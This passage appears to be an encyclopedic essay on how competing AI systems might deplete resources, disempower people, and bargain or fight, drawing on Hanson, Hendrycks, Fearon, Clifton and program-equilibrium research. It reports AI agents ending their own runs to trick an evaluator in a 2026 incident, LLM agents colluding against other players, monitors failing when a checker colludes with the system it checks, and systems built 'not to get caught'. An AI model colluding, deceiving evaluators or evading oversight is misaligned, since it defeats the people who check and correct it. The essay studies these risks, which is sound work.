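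However, the colonists don't use up everything they pass. Because selection favors speed, they leave behind resources that take a long time to exploit. Hanson compares them to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched, and he suggests that a wave of colonists could have passed our own solar system without our noticing.

The result also depends on conditions that may not apply to AI systems on Earth. Selection needs many generations, and *Space races*, a later study of how fast a civilisation could settle the universe, points out that colonists who travel long distances at each step would have few. When Wei Dai asked in 1998 whether only the borders between competing regions would be under pressure, Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said finding out would take a model. In his 2008 essay *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*,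 he wrote that whether our descendants strip their surroundings or live sustainably depends on how strongly they coordinate.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that natural selection applies to AI because it needs only systems that vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread. One company might tell its AI system not to break the law, while another tells its system not to get caught. The second system has all the first one's options and more, so it will generally perform better, and other companies will copy it. If some developers build systems that care about people, others will outcompete them with systems that care less.

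Having more options is not always an advantage, since a company whose system breaks the law risks fines and may lose customers. People also do much of the selecting, and they can choose systems for obedience, as farmers have bred cattle to be docile. Hendrycks expects people to give up this control for the sake of efficiency as the systems prove reliable. Whether selection favours greed also depends on the setting. In simulations by Willis and colleagues, copying successful AI assistants spread restrained strategies in small groups and greedy ones in large groups.

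The more growth a restrained system gives up for people's sake, the faster it falls behind. The table compares two systems that start at the same size, a greedy one that grows by 17 per cent a year and a restrained one that gives up part of that growth.

| What the restrained system gives up | Its size compared with the greedy one after 27 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed amount, equal to 1% of its first year's growth | 99% | 99% |
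| 1% of its growth every year | 96% | 86% |
| 10% of its growth every year | 67% | 23% |
| Half of its growth every year | 13% | 0.05% |

A system that provides people with a fixed amount of resources hardly falls behind its rivals, because that amount becomes trivial as the system grows. Christiano made a similar point when he told Critch that the loss of efficiency needed to preserve human values seems very small, even over cosmological time. Critch agreed that supporting people would be a small burden in the long run. He was more worried about the early years, when he expected systems that ignore human values to gain a considerable advantage.

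Feeding people may put a restrained system at only the small disadvantage in the table's first row, while waiting for them to approve every important decision could put it at the large disadvantage in the last. Competition might then remove human control without removing the food supply, at least at first. Nobody has measured either disadvantage for systems of this kind. The calculation also assumes that the two systems grow peacefully alongside each other. If the larger system can destroy the smaller one, even a small disadvantage could be fatal.

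### Who could enforce a limit

Hanson's colonists race because nobody can own a star before reaching it, whereas most land on Earth already has an owner. An AI system has to buy or rent land to use it, unless it can take it by force or fraud. As good sites become scarce, their price rises and expansion becomes less profitable. Scarcity also raises the price of electricity, which discourages anyone from running more copies of a system.

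Nobody owns the atmosphere, however, so prices alone won't protect it. A government has to tax or limit what companies release into it. Carl Shulman, who also commented on Critch's post, thought that governments would act in time if their own AI systems gave them honest warnings. He argued that the leading powers are few enough to negotiate with one another and strong enough to restrain everyone else. In 2021 the United States produced more than $20 trillion of a world economy of about $130 trillion, and China more than $14 trillion. The leading powers have regulated companies for far less serious reasons than human extinction. But he said the situation could change if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers before those powers could stop them.

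Critch is less confident. In one version of his story, some countries relax their rules to attract automated companies, and the others follow or decline in importance. Governments could shut the companies down only by fighting a civil war against them and the people who depend on them. In the discussion, he gave at least a 10 per cent chance that two or more cultures would race each other to human extinction in this way this century. He gave about a 3 per cent chance that a single power would take over the world. Both figures are his personal judgements.

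Governments might also lose interest in protecting their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded by taxing AI companies' profits instead of people's wages has less reason to give its citizens a say. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would weaken the rules meant to restrain them. Property rights might then protect people less, because they depend on the government to enforce them.

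Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, finds it implausible that people would put up with AI systems using up what they depend on. In *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), he complains that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it. He expects organised opposition and major social conflict, possibly before the most capable systems exist. Communities and governments already restrict data centres and crawlers, so some resistance seems very likely.

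Efforts to stop the process might not succeed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that pressures in the economy, politics and culture would reinforce one another and keep people from noticing the danger and coordinating to stop it. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that the process would run smoothly to its end, but conflict could also make the danger worse if frightened governments raced to build more powerful systems. Hadfield and Koh (2025), who surveyed research on economies with AI agents, leave open which institutions such markets would need.

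### Whether people would go without

People can also lose access to a resource that has not been depleted. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can no longer afford necessities, even as the economy grows.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2018) consider an economy where machines can do all human work and factories can keep making more of them. Labour becomes plentiful but land stays scarce, so wages fall, land prices rise, and landowners receive the gains. People who rent their homes may be worse off even if their wages still buy as many manufactured goods as before.

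*Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Korinek, 2018) presents a related model that treats humans and machines as two populations sharing a fixed factor such as land or energy. As long as machines are not very productive, a larger population of one leaves less for the other. According to Darden's *The rise of artificially intelligent agents*, which quotes Korinek, superintelligent systems could take so much of the economy's scarce resources that most people fall below subsistence. The article compares this to the catastrophe Thomas Malthus predicted in 1798, when he argued that population would outgrow the food supply.

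A common reply is that comparative advantage would always give people something to sell. Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals in an hour, while a person can write one report or cook two meals. The system is better at both, but cooking a meal takes it as long as writing five reports, and takes the person only as long as writing half a report. Both gain if the system buys ten meals from the person for 20 reports. The system can write 50 reports in the time it would have spent cooking, and the person receives 20 reports for five hours of work instead of the five they could have written.

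This shows that people can gain from trade, but not that they will earn enough to live on. In the example, the AI system's time is scarce, and the cook needs nothing that machines also need. But a plot of land that can grow enough food for one worker might also hold solar panels that could power machines doing the work of ten. Ignoring the cost of the machines, a company would pay up to ten workers' output to rent the plot, while the worker could pay at most their own output. The worker still has a comparative advantage in something, but can't afford the land that grows their food.

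A worker who owned the plot would be much better off, because they could keep farming it. The danger is greatest for people who own no land, shares or other property. Governments can reduce this danger by taxing land and sharing the proceeds. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that such a tax does not reduce the amount of land, so it can compensate workers without holding back production. In their model, machines that replace workers can then leave everyone better off. Expensive land also gives inventors a reason to find ways to use less of it. The tax helps only if a government is still willing and able to collect it from whoever owns the land.

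The resources in Critch's stories also differ in how easily anyone could exhaust them. Oxygen would be extremely hard to use up. It makes up about 209,500 of every million molecules of dry air, and the world now loses about 4 of those 209,500 a year, mainly because people burn fossil fuels. At that rate, losing 1 per cent of the oxygen would take about 500 years, though pollution could make air dangerous much sooner.

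Fresh water is easier to deplete but also easier to replace. Removing the salt from a cubic metre of seawater takes about 3.5 kilowatt-hours. Supplying 8 billion people with 100 litres a day each would take about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year, or 3 per cent of the world's current electricity generation, plus the energy to pump the water inland. Farming needs far more water than households do, so food would be harder to secure than drinking water. But in an economy with a hundred times today's electricity, the household supply would take only a few hundredths of 1 per cent of the total, so people would go thirsty only if whoever controlled the power would not spare them that much.

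## Whether capable AI systems would agree to stop the waste

Rivals that spend heavily on a contest would all be better off if they agreed on the likely result and kept what they would have spent. AI systems able to run an economy should be able to see this, so perhaps they would negotiate instead of fighting or racing. Political scientists have studied whether states could do the same, because wars destroy things both sides could have shared.

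### The deal that both sides prefer

Suppose two AI systems can fight over a prize worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning and loses 10 by fighting, so each expects to end up with 40. Any split that gives both more than 40 is better for them than a fight, so the first system could receive anything between 40 and 60.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed that such a range exists under very broad conditions. If one side would win with probability p, and fighting costs the two sides fractions c₁ and c₂ of the prize, both prefer peace whenever that side's share is between p − c₁ and p + c₂. A side that would win 80 per cent of the time can demand between 70 and 90 in this example, so its strength changes the terms but still leaves room for a deal. The range is wider if fighting is more destructive or if the rivals dislike gambling.

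However, a settlement doesn't necessarily stop the rivals from arming, because its terms depend on who would win a fight. Suppose the odds follow Tullock's raffle and the two systems always settle in the middle of the range. An extra dollar spent on arms then raises a system's share by as much as it would have raised its chance of winning, so each system still spends 25. They save the 20 that fighting would have cost, but together they still waste 50 on arms. The lecture notes *The Causes of War* list the cost of staying armed as one reason rational rivals might fight, since one war can cost less than arming forever. To end the waste, the systems would have to limit their arms as well as divide the prize.

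### Bluffing about strength

Rivals may fail to reach a deal because one knows something about its own strength that the other doesn't. Suppose two systems compete for a resource worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. The second system has either a 50 or an 80 per cent chance of winning, and the first considers both equally likely. An offer of 70 would satisfy the second system in either case and leave the first with 30. An offer of 40 would satisfy only a weak opponent. The first system would then keep 60 if its opponent is weak and average 10 from a fight if its opponent is strong, for an overall average of 35. Because 35 is more than 30, the first system makes the low offer, which leads to a fight half the time.

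A strong opponent can't prove its strength just by claiming it, because a weak one would make the same claim. Giving proof can also weaken the side that gives it. Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Japanese leaders thought they had about an even chance of winning if they attacked at once, while the Russians were almost certain they would win. Fearon argues that Japan couldn't correct Russia's overconfidence without revealing its plans, which would have made them less likely to work.

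Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* describes a way for AI systems to negotiate without learning each other's secret plans. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of human work.) Each system could make a copy of itself, which a human general can't do, and the copies could inspect each other and send back only the facts needed to reach a bargain.

This might not work for very complex systems. Clifton points out that the only way to learn how hard such a system would fight may be to run resource-intensive simulations of it, and that its rival may be unable to check that it has disclosed everything. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein expects information failures to be especially likely between AI systems and humans, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and the two sides may analyse the same information differently.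 AI systems might therefore learn to settle disputes with each other before they can settle them with people.

### Promises that stop paying

Even rivals with no secrets may be unable to trust a deal. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose two systems are dividing resources worth 100, a fight would lose each of them 10, and whichever attacks first wins everything 70 per cent of the time. Attacking first is then worth 60 to either system, and no division of 100 gives both of them 60. If attacking first won only 55 per cent of the time, it would be worth 45, and an even split would hold. Such agreements would be harder to keep if a system could disable its rival with a cyberattack before the rival could respond.

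A deal may also break down because one side is growing stronger. Suppose two rivals divide 100 every year for two years, and the winner of a war takes everything from then on. One of them has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war this year but only a 20 per cent chance next year. If it fights now, it expects 160 minus the 10 it loses by fighting, or 150. If it waits, it can get at most 100 this year, and next year it will have to accept 10, which is all it could then expect from a war. It therefore attacks. Both sides would have preferred a deal that gave the declining side 155 over the two years, but at least 55 of that would have to come next year, when the rival would need to give only 10 to avoid a war.

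This problem could be severe for AI systems, whose abilities sometimes jump when developers add data and computing power. The rising side could remedy it by limiting its own growth or handing over part of the gain. European states sometimes did this in the eighteenth century, when a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. Goldstein proposes capping increases in AI capabilities for the same reason.

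Rivals can still make a deal over a prize they cannot divide, such as sole control of a satellite network, by drawing lots or by one buying out the other. Fearon thought that indivisible prizes could in principle explain wars but rarely do, and Powell (2006) argued that even when a prize is indivisible, there are deals that both sides prefer to fighting. But Clifton notes that the loser of a lottery has no reason to give up the prize unless something enforces the result, so the problem of trust remains.

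AI systems might solve that problem with what Clifton calls a value handshake. They would jointly build a new system whose goal is to carry out their treaty, then hand control to it. Each would have to check the new system's goal and be sure that the other had given up its separate power.

### Programs that read one another

Programs that can read each other's code can make promises conditional on what that code contains. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, applied this idea to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Tullock's raffle for 100 dollars poses a similar problem, because two rivals spend 25 dollars each even though spending a dollar each would give them the same odds.

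Now suppose that each rival submits a program to bid for it, and each program can read the other's text before bidding. Both rivals submit the following program:

1. Compare the other program's text with this one.
2. If they are identical, spend 1 dollar.
3. Otherwise, spend 25 dollars.

The texts match, so each program spends a dollar and each rival makes 49 dollars on average. If one rival submits a different program, the texts differ and the other program spends 25 dollars. The first rival can then make at most 25 dollars, so it has no reason to switch. The agreement holds in a single round without courts, reputation or trust. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) finds the same program in work from 1984 and 1988, which predates Tennenholtz's paper.

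Cooperation that depends on two programs having identical text is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a programmer who adds a comment to one program. The comment doesn't change what the program does, but the texts no longer match, so the two programs stop cooperating.

Later programs respond to the other program's behaviour instead of its text. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed one that cooperates with some small probability, say 5 per cent, and otherwise does whatever the other program would do against it. It can find this out by running the other program, which may in turn run the first, and so on. The chain ends after about 20 steps on average, when one of the simulated programs cooperates without running another. Every program back up the chain then copies that choice, so two programs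 of this kind always cooperate. A program that always cheats gains from this one only 5 per cent of the time.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that this program does not generally work with three or more players. They designed programs that support many more agreements, but these programs need a shared source of random numbers to reach all the agreements Tennenholtz found possible.

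*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, a program that cheats unless it can find a proof, within a set length, that its opponent will cooperate. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that if the permitted length is long enough, two copies of this program both find the proof and cooperate, even though each can cooperate only after proving that the other will.

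These results assume that each system runs the program its rival has read. An AI system could show one program and run another, or change its program after the inspection. A modern AI model also consists mostly of billions of numbers, and nobody can yet prove from them how it will behave. Its owner may not want to reveal them, since a rival could copy the model. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) similarly argues that requiring agents to reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical.

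Tennenholtz's players avoid part of this difficulty because one shared computer runs both programs. A blockchain can serve as the shared computer for tokens recorded on it, since anyone can check which code it runs, but it can't confirm that a system has no hidden factory.

However, rivals may not need complete information about each other to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues simulated prisoner's dilemma games in which each program had only partial information about its opponent. The more information the programs had, the more they cooperated, both in equilibrium and when more successful programs spread at the expense of others.

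### Racing to commit first

Systems that can make binding promises can also make binding demands. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1956 that a bargainer can gain by committing irreversibly. In the example with a prize of 100, suppose one system makes itself unable to accept less than 59. The other can take 41 or fight for an expected 40, so it takes 41. Whichever system commits first gets 9 more than it would from an even split.

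Both systems may therefore hurry to commit, and if both demand 59 before seeing the other's demand, they fight. A system loses little by fighting instead of giving in, because it gets 40 rather than 41. If they decide at the same moment and neither knows what the other will do, there is an equilibrium in which each makes that demand 90 per cent of the time, so they fight in 81 per cent of cases. If the demand were 55, leaving 45 for a system that gives in, they would fight in 25 per cent of cases. In other equilibria one system makes the demand and the other gives in, but they would first have to settle which one gives in.

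Program equilibrium has the same problem, because programs that can read each other's code still have to choose among many possible agreements. Tennenholtz proved that programs can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure against the others' harshest punishment. In the raffle, two programs could agree to spend a dollar each, which gives each of them 49 dollars, or they could agree that one spends 3 dollars and the other 1, which gives them 72 and 24.

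Clifton therefore treats incompatible demands as a danger that better commitment and disclosure cannot remove, and notes that a greater ability to commit could make it worse. One safeguard is a second commitment that applies if the first ones clash, such as an agreed procedure for bargaining again. But if the fallback is an even split, a system risks nothing by demanding 59 first, so the procedure must also discourage greedy opening demands.

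Spite also makes agreement harder. If each system values its rival's loss half as much as its own gain, the range of acceptable splits shrinks from 40–60 to about 47–53. Clifton suggests that training could produce spite if developers select the systems that score highest relative to their opponents, since a system can improve its rank by hurting a competitor.

### Newcomers and copies

A deal between two systems may not last if others can join the competition. Suppose they pay every newcomer 5 to stay out, and launching a new system costs 3. More newcomers will appear as long as the payments continue, just as boats keep arriving at a profitable fishery. AI systems are much easier to copy than states, so an agreement among them would probably need a limit on who can create more.

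Copies of an AI system might find it easier to agree with one another, because they share the same code and each can predict fairly well what the others will do. But their goals can still conflict. Two copies of a trading program have conflicting goals if each tries to enrich its own user, and two copies that started with the same goal may end up with different ones if their owners retrain them differently. In Piatti and colleagues' simulation, groups of identical agents repeatedly emptied the lake of fish.

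Other agents have cooperated when game theory might not predict it. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on a July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others. They were trying to trick the system that evaluated them, so their cooperation helped them do something people had not authorised.

### Deals at outsiders' expense

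Language models also make deals that harm other participants when researchers give them the opportunity. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents a private advantage that they could share with a partner. Most of the models accepted even when the researchers described the advantage as unfair to the others. The partners then coordinated against the remaining players and pulled ahead of them. Some models refused the advantage when it was described as unfair but accepted it when the description was neutral.

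The researchers supplied both the advantage and the offer to use it, so the study doesn't show that agents would look for such deals themselves. Most of the models also accepted fair tools, so some may accept whatever they are offered. But the results weaken the hope that AI systems trained to be helpful would refuse to join an alliance against outsiders. Earlier experiments had found models dividing up markets and sellers coordinating in auctions.

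Collusion could also remove a protection against AI systems. Developers plan to use some systems to check the work of others, and this fails if the checker cooperates with the system it checks. Duclaux and colleagues therefore treat cooperation in their games as a danger and suggest limiting what such systems can learn about each other. But the same information could help rival systems avoid an arms race, so developers may have to choose between reducing waste and preventing collusion.

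### When peace between machines costs people more

AI systems that make peace may build on farmland faster than systems that fight, because they have more resources left. If each unit of the prize of 100 is enough to build on one hectare, people lose 80 hectares when the two systems fight and 100 when they make peace.

Peace between AI systems would help people if the fighting did enough damage. A war that ruined more than 20 additional hectares would be worse for people than the settlement. Nuclear war between the systems would surely be worse for people than slightly faster construction. A bidding war that only used up computing time might help people by slowing the systems down.

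A deal may even depend on taking from outsiders. If both systems insist on 55, they cannot divide 100, but taking another 10 from someone else would satisfy them both. In 1772 Prussia, Austria and Russia eased tensions among themselves and avoided a costly war by each taking part of Poland, which lost about a third of its territory.

### Bringing people into the bargain

People's interests would count if they had enforceable claims. If a hectare of farmland is worth 1 unit to an AI system as a building site and the landowner would not sell for less than 3, the land stays farmland, however much the systems save by making peace. The landowner must be able to enforce the claim against both systems together, because after they settle, they could use some of the weapons they had needed against each other to take the land.

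People could also benefit if just one of the systems cared about them. With the 10 units it saved by not fighting, that system could protect about nine hectares by giving its rival a little over 1 unit for each hectare left alone. This is one of the best reasons to hope that AI systems reach agreements.

But if a system cares about people, its rivals can threaten them to extort it. A rival could prepare to build on land it doesn't want, just to win concessions for stopping. Clifton discusses a proposal called surrogate goals, in which developers design a system to respond to a threat of something harmless, such as simulating clouds, as if it were a threat to what its overseer values. A rival could then make the harmless threat instead, and nobody would suffer if it carried the threat out. This works only if the rival believes that the harmless threat will be just as effective.

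A party gains little from negotiating if it can neither hurt nor help the others. If humans would defeat an AI system 1 per cent of the time and could inflict losses worth half a per cent of the prize, the system would expect to get 98.5 per cent of the prize by fighting and would accept no less in a deal. People could get at most 1.5 per cent, and might get nothing. Goldstein limits his analysis to AI systems with roughly human levels of power because bargaining models do not apply when one side is vastly more powerful, as people are when they step on ant-hills.

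Within that limit, he suggests letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions, so that they have a reason to settle disputes by voting. But AI systems can be copied far faster than children can grow up to vote, so voting rules would have to prevent the systems from outnumbering everyone else. Goldstein also worries that humans and AI systems lack the similarities that have helped enemies agree on limits in war, such as both sides having cities they want spared.

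People would also be the declining side if AI systems kept getting stronger. As in the two-year example, a promise to treat people well later is worth little unless something stops the systems from breaking it once they can. People therefore stand to gain most by negotiating while they still control the electricity, chips and factories the systems need, and by using that control to secure claims the systems cannot easily undo.

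Optimists can reply that competition rewards agreement. Suppose two pairs of systems start with equal resources. If one pair loses 20 per cent of its resources to fighting every year and the other settles, the pair that settles will have about nine times as much after ten years. More capable systems should also be better at checking each other's promises. On this view, wasteful systems either learn to bargain or lose influence.

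AI systems might not be able to reach an agreement in time. Clifton argues that early systems might be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect one another or build a successor to enforce a treaty, and that a system that paused to develop these abilities could put itself at a critical disadvantage. If the systems do survive that period and agree, growth would give them a reason to keep peace with one another, but also a reason to exclude any party whose share would take more resources than it could contribute or destroy.
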